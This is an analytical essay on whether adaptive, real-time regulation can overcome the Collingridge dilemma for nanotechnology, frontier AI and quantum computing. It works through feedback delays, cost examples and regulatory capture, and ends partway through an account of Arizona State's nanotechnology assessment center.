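# Real-time governance of fast-moving technologies: can adaptive oversight keep pace with AI and quantum development?

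## What real-time governance is and the dilemma it is meant to escape

The Collingridge dilemma is that people can still change a technology early on, when they do not know what it will do to society, but find it hard to change once they do know. David Collingridge described it in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. Real-time governance is one proposed way out. Regulators watch a technology while laboratories and companies are still developing it and revise the rules as evidence arrives, so that nobody has to predict the effects or wait for the harm. Governments and researchers have tried versions of the idea on nanotechnology, artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum technology.

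### Missing knowledge and missing power

Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the original wording, which is more careful than most paraphrases. In a technology's early stages, Collingridge wrote, people cannot know enough about the harm "to warrant controlling its development", and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". An official in the early years may therefore suspect a danger but lack evidence strong enough to justify a restriction to the people it would burden. Late control is still possible, but expensive.

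*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, distinguishes two things a society needs to manage these risks. One is knowledge of the risks and the activities that cause them. The other is control, which combines technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. Knowledge is scarce early because a technology's effects show up only when people use it widely and rearrange work and daily life around it. By then, control is scarce because firms, workers and customers have a stake in keeping things as they are. This build-up of investment, habits and interests is called entrenchment. The dilemma is hard because growing use produces both the evidence of risk and the resistance to control.

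Collingridge studied the history of the motor car alongside nuclear power and pollution, and the car's early years in Britain illustrate the point. In Hansard (1905), the official record of Parliament, an MP asks whether an inquiry into the Motor-Car Act of 1903 could consider roadside cottagers who suffered from the dust that cars threw up, and the minister answers that it could. A year later, according to Hansard (1906), farmers in Cheshire and other counties were complaining of damage from dust, and another minister was passing their councils' resolutions to the Royal Commission that ran the inquiry. Parliament was attentive, and the industry was still small. Even in the United States, where cars spread quickly, owners had registered only about 8,000 in 1900, rising to almost 500,000 by 1910. But dust was the harm that people could already see. Exhaust smog and suburbs where nobody can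 manage without a car come from mass use, which Britain did not yet have in 1906. By the time it did, many people made their living from cars or needed one to get to work. Clean-air rules came eventually, but, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts it, "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first".

A regulator can lack knowledge of a technology's risks without lacking control over it, or the other way round. The same article points out that a brand-new machine may do harm through a mechanism that scientists already understand, such as the pollutants from burning fuel. Nuclear power is closer to the reverse case. Its rare accidents are hard to assess in advance, but control is easier because the risk sits in a small number of plants with technically competent operators. It therefore matters whether a reform improves knowledge or control. Better monitoring gives regulators more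 knowledge, but they may still lack the power to act. As *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes, Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. He favoured technologies that people can correct cheaply when they turn out badly.

### The pacing problem is about something else

The pacing problem is the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), a collection, did much to popularize the phrase. Andrew Askland's introduction gives privacy law as an example. Legislators write a rule to fit a particular way of handling data, companies change their methods, and the wording of the rule no longer covers what they do. Larry Downes had stated the general claim in 2009 as a law of modern life: "technology changes exponentially,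 but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally".

The dilemma seems distinct from the pacing problem, although Adam Thierer's essay *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018), where Downes's line appears, treats it as essentially the pacing problem restated. A parliament that could pass a statute in an afternoon would have no pacing problem, but in 1906 it would still have had little reason to legislate about exhaust, and half a century later it would still have had to face opposition from motorists and manufacturers. A law can also lag behind a technology whose effects everybody understands, simply because the legislature is busy. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two apart, citing Marchant and the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses for the pacing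 problem and describing it as something that compounds the dilemma.

Writing on AI often blurs the distinction. *The Moral Check* (2026) observes that by the time anyone formally identifies a bias or failure in a model, developers have moved on by several generations, and it calls this lag an instance of the Collingridge dilemma. Faster legislation would remove only part of the lag. A more useful quantity is the feedback delay, the time from the first usable sign of a problem to a change in what developers do. Slow detection and slow law both add to this delay, as does the time companies spend resisting or complying.

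### Three uses of "real-time"

"Real-time governance" has no settled definition, and people who use the phrase or its relatives have rather different arrangements in mind.

The oldest of these is real-time technology assessment, which David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed in 2002. It means studying a technology's social effects within the research programme that produces it. Scientists and their funders respond to the findings, often before there is a product to regulate.

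A second use concerns data. *Algorithmic regulation*, by Yeung, describes systems that continuously collect data from the activity under regulation, then refine their own operation or prompt someone to refine it. In finance, Hofmann, Zetzsche and Pflücke examine software that builds flows of data into the regulatory process in *The Changing Nature of 'Regulation by Information'*, subtitled "Towards Real-time Regulation?" For AI, *Agile AI governance*, by Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga, proposes replacing occasional audits with continuous monitoring, including alarms for unusual behaviour and automated attacks that probe a model for faults. Banifatemi is an executive at the technology company Cognizant, and the article recommends a Cognizant product, so its proposals call for some caution. The plan also has a gap, because much of this monitoring would run inside companies and would be no use to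 a regulator with no right to see the results. Few laws grant that right. The European Union's Digital Services Act provides for direct access to data from the largest online platforms, but most of the EU's other recent digital laws rely on periodic reports, or on notices of serious incidents within one to three days.

Other writers mean rules with revision built in. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends periodic review and repeated updating as the default for emerging technologies, and the risk-research body IRGC, in *Risk regulation*, promotes what it calls planned adaptive regulation. Such a rule specifies in advance when it will be reviewed, on what evidence and by whom. Calling this "real-time" is a stretch, since reviews are usually years apart. But it gives someone the job of changing the rule, which a research programme or a stream of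 data does not do.

Real-time governance in the full sense would need both continuous monitoring and revision while people are still developing the technology and already using it.

### Adaptive, agile and anticipatory governance

Adaptive governance is any oversight that its designers intend from the start to revise as evidence comes in. Real-time governance is its strongest form. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) breaks the method into steps: act on the best evidence available, state the uncertainties, monitor the outcomes, and revise the controls. It justifies this method by describing an "evidence dilemma", in which officials can neither wait for proof of every risk nor restrict a technology broadly on speculation. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) contrasts the approach with "one-and-done" rules, but concedes that flexible oversight can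 be thin or open to capture by industry. The idea predates the current concern with AI. Smith and van Zwanenberg describe how a British Royal Commission answered the control dilemma by calling for adaptive management, a regime that would stay vigilant and avoid technological inflexibility.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy, prefers the term "agile governance". Winickoff and King, in *Why innovation needs smarter governance, not just faster tech*, define it by adaptability, collaboration and learning by doing. It overlaps heavily with adaptive governance but puts more weight on helping innovators and working alongside them. In one of their examples, Dutch authorities worked with companies and researchers to test connected and autonomous vehicles on real roads, then used the results to adjust policy and technical standards.

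Anticipatory governance concerns what institutions do before evidence about a technology is available. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), following Guston, defines it as an institution's capacity to manage emerging technologies while intervention can still be effective. Uricchio and Scagliola (2026), in *Governing the Rule Space*, stress that the aim is to build capabilities for several possible futures without predicting which will come. Building these capabilities is separate from amending rules regularly, and an institution could do either without the other. The term is used loosely, however. Chatham House's *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (2021) counts codes of conduct as anticipatory partly because officials can update them easily, which is a feature of adaptive governance.

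Future-proofing sounds similar to adaptive governance, but it aims to avoid revising the law rather than plan for revision. Drafters choose broad, technology-neutral language so that a law will still fit after the technology has changed.

### The main instruments

Governments assemble adaptive oversight from a fairly small stock of legal devices. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) finds several in the EU's AI Act alone, among them sandboxes and testing in real-world conditions. The ones that matter most for nanotechnology, AI and quantum technology are these:

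- A review clause obliges an authority to re-examine a rule by a certain date or at regular intervals.
- Delegated powers let a minister, an agency or the European Commission change specified parts of a law without a new act of the legislature.
- A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company uses a product under relaxed or special rules for a limited time.
- Pre-approved changes are modifications that a manufacturer may make without a fresh application, because the regulator accepted their limits beforehand.
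- Incident reporting requires companies to tell an authority about failures within a set time.
- A capability threshold attaches extra duties to a product once it reaches a measured level of performance, or of some proxy such as the computing power that went into it.
- Technical standards put the detail into documents that expert bodies can rewrite without amending the statute.

Some of these tools include a trigger, meaning an event, date or measured value that requires or allows an authority to revise a rule. A sandbox may have no trigger, in which case its lessons lead to a revision only if someone chooses to act on them.

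### Nanotechnology, frontier AI and quantum computing

Nanotechnology is the design and use of materials with structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, a nanometre being a millionth of a millimetre. Substances can behave differently at that scale. Gold particles look red, for instance, and a gram of fine particles has far more surface on which to react than a gram in one lump. Nanotechnology is the slowest-moving of the three technologies at the end of 2026, and manufacturers have used nanomaterials in sunscreens, coatings and composites for decades. The concern is that nanomaterials may be toxic in ways that tests on the bulk substance would miss, especially when workers inhale the particles. Long, thin carbon nanotubes worry toxicologists because they are shaped like asbestos fibres.

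Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their generality is new. One model can draft a contract, write software and answer a medical question, so a regulator cannot sort it by intended use as it would a drug or an aircraft part. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* reports substantial recent gains in mathematics, software engineering and scientific reasoning, which came from extra training after the main run and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. By the end of 2026, such models were settling mathematical questions that had been open for decades, and developers were releasing new versions within months of the last. The feared harms include discrimination and threats to national security. Carvão and colleagues cite a 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and executives ranked the risk of extinction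 from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, physical systems such as single ions or tiny superconducting circuits, whose state is a weighted combination of 0 and 1. Physicists write the state as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers; a measurement gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ such weights, one for each possible string of n bits, and for 300 qubits that is more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. A measurement returns only one string and the other possibilities are lost, so a quantum computer cannot simply try every answer at once and read out the right one. A quantum algorithm has to make the weights of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers reinforce each other, as waves do. Researchers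 know how to do this for some problems, including factoring large numbers and simulating molecules. For most everyday computing, a quantum computer has no known advantage.

Qubits are also fragile, and engineers need many physical qubits to make one reliable qubit. At the end of 2025, *Quantum Diplomacy within the Southeast Asia Quantum Ecosystem* (2025) still described the advantage of today's error-prone machines as not fully explored. In a November opinion piece, *The quantum computing race is becoming a deployment race*, Anderson (2026) saw attention moving from theoretical potential to practical application. Most of the technology's social effects therefore remain hard to foresee, as Collingridge would have expected. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) suggests that regulators take inspiration from the uncertainty in quantum physics, but the likeness is mostly verbal,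 because quantum mechanics gives exact probabilities for a known set of outcomes, while regulators facing a new technology know neither the full set of outcomes nor their probabilities.

One danger of quantum computing is an exception, because it was known before any machine could cause it. A large, reliable quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects bank transfers, software updates and state secrets, and an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them when such a machine exists. The mathematician Peter Shor published the method in 1994, when no quantum computer could run it.

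## Why faster feedback might escape the dilemma, and where the argument fails

Governments had decades of warning that quantum computers might break encryption. Few technologies come with that much warning, and advocates of real-time governance argue that regulators can usually manage without it.

The argument for faster feedback starts from the premise that nobody can reliably predict what a new technology will do to society, so some early decisions about it will be mistaken. A mistake does serious damage only if it lasts a long time or is hard to undo. If regulators can find mistakes early and correct them easily, they can let a technology go ahead without knowing where it will lead, and deal with each problem while the technology is still small enough to change. Continuous monitoring plainly helps regulators find mistakes early, but it is much less clear that it makes those mistakes easier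 to correct.

### Collingridge's own remedy

Collingridge reached a similar conclusion through philosophy. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge followed Karl Popper in denying that anyone can justify a decision in advance. Textbook decision theory covers choices under risk, where people can list the possible outcomes and attach probabilities to them. Collingridge thought that choices about new technologies are choices under ignorance, where people can do neither and so cannot calculate which option has the best expected result. He advised decision-makers to look for "corrigible" choices, meaning ones that are easy to correct. A decision is corrigible if people can discover quickly and cheaply that it was a mistake, and if the mistake does little damage, which they can repair at little expense. He considered this advice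 equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control, and to the advice to "keep your future options open".

In practice, according to Genus and Stirling, this meant that Collingridge preferred many small installations to a few large ones. Where nobody knew what a remedy would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they turn out badly. He treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure as warning signs, and found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Energy planners who expect demand to grow build extra capacity in case it does. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more, so the forecast comes true. Each round makes efficiency or small-scale supply look like the riskier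 choice.

Most of this advice concerns the technology, whereas adaptive governance mostly concerns the rules, so faster rule-making meets only part of Collingridge's condition. A regulation that a minister can amend in a week is corrigible, but if it applies to power stations that took ten years to build, they are still as hard to change as ever.

Corrigibility also costs money, as Collingridge admitted, because small units give up economies of scale and monitoring needs staff and instruments. Croy objects that in a technology's early days nobody can tell how much corrigibility to buy. If people in 1908 could not foresee what cars would do to the air, they could not have priced a system for monitoring air pollution either. It is also unclear what keeping options open means, since every decision closes some options and opens others, and people care about whether the desirable ones survive.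 Collingridge answered that an observer can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it. Croy replies that this leaves out whether the flexibility is worth its price, which depends on how frequent and how bad the mistakes will be.

Croy seems to be right about this. Correction can replace precise prediction, but someone still has to roughly guess how large the harm could be. Croy's advice, which is more modest than Collingridge's, is to pursue several lines of development while knowledge is scarce and make sure that some are easy to correct.

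### Rules with a date for their own revision

Planned adaptation applies the same thinking to regulation. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) is an initial survey of the practice in US environmental, health and safety rules. IRGC's conference report *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016) draws on McCray's definition, which combines a plan to review the rule with a programme of research aimed at gaps in regulators' knowledge. The research is easy to neglect, but without it a scheduled review may have no new evidence to consider.

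The US limits on common air pollutants are the standard example. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to revisit them periodically. Agency staff assess the published research, and an independent scientific committee checks their work. Even there, according to IRGC, the push for new research is often weaker than the review process. Some legislatures add a sunset clause, under which a rule lapses unless somebody renews it. Without such measures, outdated rules can persist. The same report gives the example of manufacturers of cast metal parts, whom regulators once required to add extra metal because nobody could be sure how strong a casting was. The requirement remains even though engineers now understand casting well.

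In *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, a 2026 paper written for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, law professors Arden Rowell and Jonathan Wiener propose making adaptive regulation the default for emerging technologies. They start from four features that such technologies often share: regulators know little about them at first, they keep changing, they may bring extreme harms or benefits, and the people who build or run them may react to regulation by evading it or campaigning against it. Rowell and Wiener propose adaptive regulation to address the first two. For extreme outcomes, they recommend describing the possible extremes and planning for them with scenarios. For reactions, they recommend preparing to cope with the harm that gets through as well as trying to prevent it. So even these advocates of adaptive regulation do not offer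 revising rules alone as a remedy for catastrophe or evasion.

Their paper belongs to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's series *The Next Frontier*. Another contribution to the series, Steven Wegener's *Evidence-First Regulation*, shows how mild planned adaptation can be. Wegener proposes that agencies write a learning plan and revisit their original assumptions at scheduled review points. Because the review points would be nonbinding, an agency could confirm that it had been wrong and still leave the rule unchanged.

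### What a delay costs

The feedback delay has three parts. Detection lasts from the first usable sign of a problem until someone with responsibility notices it. Decision lasts from then until an authority settles on a response. Compliance lasts from the decision until developers change what they do.

Each part of the delay has its own causes, so a reform may shorten one without affecting the others. Real-time technology assessment, which places social scientists inside the research programme, aims at detection, as does most monitoring software. Decisions are often slow even when the evidence is available. IRGC lists trans fats among its cautionary tales because regulators were slow to act on research that had already shown the harm. The economist Deborah Aiken gives one reason in *Enabling Regulation and the Alignment of Regulatory Mechanisms to Accommodate Technological Change*. An agency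 can change how a rule achieves its aim fairly easily, but reopening the aim also reopens the underlying judgments about risk and policy, which slows everything down. The abstract of *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* likens the EU's rules to an immune system "that can detect but not respond". The speed of compliance depends largely on the product. A software company can change a setting overnight, while a car maker may need a new model.

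A simple formula shows why the total matters. If use of a technology doubles every T months and the feedback delay is L months, use grows during the delay by a factor of

2^(L/T)

If use of a technology doubles every nine months, it grows 16-fold during a 36-month regulatory delay but only doubles during a nine-month one. If harm accrues in proportion to use, the total harm over a delay of L months is proportional to 2^(L/T) − 1, where T is the doubling time in months. This is 15 for the long delay and 1 for the short one, so a delay four times as long results in 15 times the harm.

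The formula also shows that a regulator gains little by shortening only one part of the delay. Suppose the 36 months consist of 12 for detection, 18 for decision and 6 for compliance. Perfect monitoring would eliminate the detection time, but the technology would still grow more than sixfold in the remaining 24 months. If a rule came up for review only every five years, the technology would grow about a hundredfold between reviews.

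No technology's use doubles forever, and use is only a stand-in for harm or entrenchment. The formula also leaves out the risk of acting quickly, since a regulator who acts on the first sign of trouble will sometimes act on a false alarm. But it does show that how much a delay matters depends on how fast use grows. If use doubled only every ten years, it would grow by about 23 per cent in 36 months, and an ordinary legislature would be quick enough.

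### When watching beats an early safeguard

Whether to wait and watch also depends on how much late correction costs. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new technology has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a harm that would cost 400 if nobody controlled it. A safeguard installed at the start costs 30 and prevents the harm. Monitoring costs 5, and if it catches the harm, the damage so far and its correction together cost 100.

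| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 × 400 = 40 |
| Install the safeguard early | 30 |
| Watch, and always catch the harm | 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15 |
| Watch, but entrenchment raises the bill from 100 to 300 | 5 + 0.1 × 300 = 35 |
| Watch, but catch the harm only 40% of the time | 5 + 0.1 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 400) = 33 |

With the original numbers, monitoring costs half as much as the safeguard. That advantage disappears if entrenchment pushes the cost of late correction above 250, or if monitoring catches the harm less than half the time. The two weaknesses compound, so if late correction costs 175, monitoring has to catch the harm at least two-thirds of the time to be worth choosing.

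The example favors the early safeguard by assuming that officials know which one to install. Collingridge's point was that early on they often don't. If the safeguard had only an even chance of addressing the right problem, its expected cost would be 30 + 0.5 × 40 = 50, which is worse than doing nothing. This is the best argument for waiting. But Croy's objection applies here too, because someone had to supply the 1 in 10 and the 400 used in the calculation.

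### Which risks societies have managed well

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, by the environmental law scholar Edward Parson, reviews some forty years of regulation to see where industrial democracies coped and where they struggled. It explains the difference by how much knowledge and control they had. Societies do not need both in full, because strong control can make up for weak knowledge.

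Many of the successes involved new technology that did harm in familiar ways, such as a new engine that pollutes through its exhaust. Parson observes that people who want to control such technology tend to fail in their first attempts and succeed later, as the pollution grows and engineers show that cleaner methods work. Late regulation is good enough as long as the environment can withstand the damage done in the meantime.

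Nuclear power and civil aviation did well because control was strong. Operators can build in many layers of protection, and few people oppose strict safety in principle. Parson compares the roughly 4,000 early deaths that experts projected from Chernobyl with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone.

Parson also counts, with some hesitation, three scares about scientific research: the first recombinant DNA experiments, attempts to make lethal influenza viruses spread between mammals, and particle colliders that a few physicists thought might destroy the Earth. Nobody could calculate the odds, but control was strong because public agencies paid for most of the work, the scientists knew one another, and a moratorium was feasible. Both lines of biological research paused while experts assessed them. Parson concedes that humanity may simply have been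 lucky.

Many of the failures, or at least the long and bitter struggles, began when scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm in something already in wide use. Chlorofluorocarbons seemed harmless until chemists worked out in the 1970s that they destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. After such a discovery, honest scientific doubt mixes with the arguments of companies that stand to lose money, and officials may need new legal powers. Other struggles concerned risks that depend mainly on how people respond to a technology. Owners of more efficient cars drive further and undo up to a third of the fuel saving. If climate engineering looks cheap, governments may lose interest in cutting emissions. In these cases a regulator has to govern behaviour, which is harder to observe than a product and touches on people's liberties.

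AI and nanotechnology are what Parson calls weakly defined technologies, along with synthetic biology, cloning and several others. Each is a loose collection of methods and ambitions under a single name. People attach hopes, fears and demands for legislation to the name, but the activities it covers carry very different risks. A mineral particle in sunscreen and a carbon nanotube in factory air have little in common except their size, and a model that screens job applicants has little in common with one that writes software. Regulators have limited knowledge of the harm because it depends on what people decide to do with a general capability. Their control is also weak, because a rule for the whole category will catch harmless things and miss dangerous ones, and because developers can get around a fixed boundary with a small technical change, as researchers did when legislators made clumsy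 attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell work.

Monitoring can speed up feedback only after somebody has decided what to measure. The operator of a nuclear plant can measure radiation, but there is no single equivalent quantity for AI or nanotechnology. Quantum computing is not on Parson's list, but its threat to encryption looks like one of the easier cases, because the way it would do harm is well understood even though the machine is new.

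### Harm that nobody can undo

A policy of correcting mistakes offers little protection against irreversible ones. In the invented example, an irreversible harm would cause a loss of 400 whether or not anybody noticed it, and monitoring would add 5 to the total. Very large harms are a problem for this policy even when people can reverse them. If the uncontrolled harm were 4,000 instead of 400, monitoring would have to catch it more than 96 per cent of the time to beat a working early safeguard. Kolt (2024) argues that policymakers have a duty to anticipate rare catastrophes from AI as well as to deal with its present harms, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence of the damage that results from overlooking catastrophic risks.

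Defenders of adaptive governance can reply that a rule designed for revision need not start out lenient. Parson recommends deliberate over-control in high-stakes cases, including limits on some research, so long as the authority can later tighten, loosen or redirect the controls. He gives the example of gene editing, where companies were starting to sell kits for about $200. Once thousands of hobbyists own one, regulators who did not intervene earlier can only hope for the best. Parson acknowledges that companies would need a way to appeal against restrictions based on thin evidence, and that some power would pass from elected bodies to technical ones.

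*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues against starting with strict rules for AI. Restrictions in democracies might not lower the total risk, it argues, since research would continue in authoritarian states, and a powerful AI system might itself avert a war or a pandemic. This is a fair objection to broad restrictions, but it is weaker against a narrow safeguard on a specific danger. In any case, starting strict rescues adaptive governance only by giving up its most attractive premise, that regulators don't have to predict harms, because somebody must predict early on which harms would be irreversible.

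### Power that drains away while regulators learn

Real-time governance promises regulators more information, but they may lose power while they gather it. Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, tries to explain why US agencies had not regulated fracking, e-cigarettes or autonomous vehicles. US administrative law requires an agency to have strong evidence before it can issue a rule, so the agency waits and gathers information. Meanwhile, the young industry consolidates and gains political influence, so by the time the agency can justify a rule, the industry is better able to oppose it. The evidence requirement is thus a legal cause of Collingridge's dilemma, and better monitoring could make the problem worse by giving officials a respectable reason to keep waiting.

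The natural reply is to settle legal authority before the evidence arrives. Winter and Bullock propose that governments hold back from heavy AI regulation for now but spend lavishly on preparing for it, by hiring experts, setting up secure testing, and obtaining flexible legal powers and rights to information. These preparations take years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late. Their case for almost unlimited spending assumes a real possibility that AI will transform society on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years, but the point about lead times does not depend on that assumption. A legislature can go further and enact a duty that takes effect automatically when a measurement crosses a set threshold. Industry would then have to get a law repealed, which is usually harder than blocking one.

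Neither device removes entrenchment, however. A rich industry can lobby an agency not to use its powers, or a legislature to take them away. The half of Collingridge's remedy that concerns the technology addresses entrenchment more directly. It consists of keeping alternatives alive, avoiding dependence on one supplier or design, and building in small units, none of which monitoring does.

Many regulators are also too weak to use fast information. Georgetown Law (2025) describes agencies that struggle to turn a value such as protecting sensitive personal information into workable requirements for networked software. Their procedures are reactive, and they find it hard to revisit a result once they have reached it. The paper proposes letting regulators act sooner and experiment. That would help, but a legislature has to grant the powers and pay for the staff, so reforming a weak regulator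 also takes time.

### Rules that firms can see moving

Developers adjust to the rules. The EU's threshold for the most powerful AI models, for example, is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* expects companies to respond by splitting a model into several products, each trained to just under that limit. Better algorithms could also yield the same capabilities from less computing. A regulator who can move the threshold is clearly better off than one who cannot, so evasion is partly a reason to revise rules, but it is also a reason to test them for loopholes before they take effect. At the IRGC conference, the engineer Granger Morgan recommended "red teams" to work out how companies might game a proposed rule while it is still easy to fix. Still, each revision gives companies something new to game, and they usually understand their own products better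 than the regulator does.

Frequent revision is a problem for investors, because a company planning a factory or a clinical trial wants to know what the law will require in five years. Attendees at the conference heard that firms dislike variable policy and suspect that revisions will only ever make rules stricter. Regulators also have reasons to leave rules alone, since a change may look arbitrary or cast doubt on the reasons for the old rule. Planning revisions in advance is meant to address these concerns by letting companies know when a rule may change and on what grounds. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* adds that a regulatory sandbox can reduce uncertainty, because officials tell participants what compliance involves before the product goes on sale.

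These replies are only partly right, because companies can know the date of a review without knowing its result. In 2012 the US government set fuel-economy standards for cars up to 2025, with a mid-term review due in 2017. The price of oil then fell much further than expected, and by 2016 the original calculation of costs and benefits was in doubt. Car makers knew when the review was due but still didn't know what to build. Predictability also conflicts with responsiveness, because a fixed timetable makes the regulator wait for the next date, while a regulator who can respond at any moment gives investors little to rely on. A trigger tied to published evidence is a reasonable compromise, if people can agree on one.

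Every revision is also a chance to lobby, and over time lobbying can lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The risk looks serious for AI because, according to *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, most of the expertise and computing power is inside the companies. Collingridge had a similar worry. Genus and Stirling recall his discussion of Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings led to an erroneous limit for safe exposure. A regulator who faithfully updates a rule to match the science will still go wrong if one interest dominates that science. Revisions can also result from political pressure. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) reports fears that the EU would change its AI Act under pressure from the United States, and regards such adjustments as a normal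 part of regulation.

The usual defence against capture is to separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide, and to fund the assessment independently, as the Clean Air Act's scientific committee is supposed to ensure. Established firms often like existing rules because they have adapted to them and newcomers have not. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws for new technologies habitually entrench incumbents and suppress experiments, and would prefer fewer such laws. If so, leaving a rule unchanged does not protect against capture. But an adaptive regime gives the best-resourced party many more chances to win, so it needs better safeguards than a static one.

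### Five questions for any case

The objections apply more strongly to some arrangements than to others, so it makes sense to judge real-time governance case by case. Five questions distinguish arrangements that shorten the feedback delay from those that only produce reports.

- What did people watch? They may have tracked the harm itself, a proxy such as computing power or tonnage, or only whether companies had filed their paperwork.
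- What triggered a change? A date, a measured value and a scandal are all possible triggers, and so is political pressure that has little to do with evidence.
- Who could act? Somebody needs the legal power to change the rule, the staff to use that power, and enough independence to use it against the wishes of the industry.
- How long did it take? The clock starts at the first usable sign of a problem, and the time divides into detection, decision and compliance.
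- Did it alter what developers did? A regulator can revise a rule promptly and change nothing, if developers already met the new standard or felt free to ignore it.

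## The Arizona State experiment with real-time assessment of nanotechnology

In the 2001 fiscal year, the US government put more than $400 million into a nanotechnology initiative and promised sweeping benefits. The technology entrepreneur Bill Joy had warned that the same research could lead to self-replicating machines, with disastrous results. Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, argued that policymakers did not have to decide which forecast was right. Building codes and emergency plans greatly reduce hurricane damage, even though nobody can predict an individual hurricane far in advance. Guston and Sarewitz recommended taking small steps and then closely observing the results, with the observation starting inside the laboratories.

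Previous forms of technology assessment started later in the research process. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1974 to 1995, but such offices usually needed a political trigger to begin a study and worked at a distance from the scientists. Guston and Sarewitz proposed including social scientists in the research programme from the outset, at the cost of a small percentage of its budget. Besides speeding up detection, this could bypass the decision stage of the feedback delay, because a scientist who has second thoughts about an experiment can change it without waiting for a regulator.

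### The four parts of the proposal

One of their examples is an idea for cleaning the air with artificial zeolites, which are crystals of aluminium, silicon and oxygen with nanoscale pores. Early work suggested that chemists could design the pores to capture particular organic pollutants. Crystals released into contaminated air would remove these pollutants as they floated, but people would also breathe the crystals in.

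Real-time technology assessment has four parts, which Guston and Sarewitz intended to run at the same time. Analogical case studies look at how people responded to similar technologies in the past. Asbestos would be an obvious analogy for airborne zeolites, one of their examples. For artificial cells, another example, they suggest genetically modified organisms, because the public reacted differently to medical and agricultural uses. Research programme mapping uses publication databases and interviews to find out which laboratories are doing what, so the assessors know whom to approach while the field is still small.

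Communication and early warning consists of studying news coverage and surveying people's hopes and fears. In the zeolite case it might show that the thought of inhaling the crystals alarms people, and show it years before a company has staked money on selling them. Technology assessment and choice then brings scientists and the public together, in these steps:

1. The assessors and a laboratory write a first scenario, S, of where the research may lead.
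2. Members of the public discuss it with the scientists, and together they work out alternatives, S′ and S″. In one of these, say, the crystals stay inside a filter.
3. The scientists talk the alternatives over with colleagues and may choose different research questions or applications.
4. Everyone records what they did, in interviews or diaries, and the assessors check whether S′ or S″ came about instead of S.

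Guston and Sarewitz derived from this what they called a testable hypothesis, that deliberation with the public will lead researchers to change their priorities and directions to enhance the desirable effects of their work and reduce the undesirable ones. The hypothesis is about scientists' choices, so it could be true even if no regulator acted and no product changed. A strict test would need comparable laboratories that held no such discussions, since scientists change direction for many reasons.

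They expected this to be difficult to carry out. Nanotechnology was already too big and varied for a single assessment, so they suggested pilot projects. They also doubted that ordinary people would turn up to discuss something so abstract. Public concern usually arises after a technology reaches the market, and with the internal combustion engine it arose long after.

The 2002 paper describes the development of technology as largely unpredictable and "thus not subject to anticipatory governance". Yet Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, uses "anticipatory governance" as the name for his programme. He had changed his vocabulary more than his position. In 2002 the phrase meant steering a technology based on a prediction. By 2010 Guston was tracing "anticipation" to Latin words for taking something in beforehand, and he used the phrase in its now usual sense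 of preparing for several possible futures. The building codes in the hurricane example would count as anticipatory governance in this later sense.

### The center and its budget

Congress created an opportunity to try real-time assessment with a 2003 law on nanotechnology research. The law called for studies of nanotechnology's effects on society, for bringing social concerns into laboratory research, and for regular public input. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds scientific research, first planned to spend about $13 million on a single Center for Nanotechnology in Society. It then split the award, giving $6.2 million to Arizona State University and $5 million to the University of California, Santa Barbara, for 2005 to 2010. Arizona State's share averaged $1.24 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of what the government had put into nanotechnology in 2001.

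Because of the smaller budget, the center dropped two of the four research themes Arizona State had proposed, "Environmental Health and Safety" and "Equity and Political Economy". The first was the theme closest to the main worry about nanomaterials, their toxicity. A version of the equity theme came back later. The center kept its themes on privacy and security, and on human identity and enhancement.

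The center's four assessment programmes roughly followed the 2002 design, though historical case studies no longer had their own programme. One mined databases of publications and patents, another surveyed the public and scientists, and a third wrote scenarios and organised public deliberation. The fourth used interviews and observation to see whether the center was changing how its partner scientists thought and worked.

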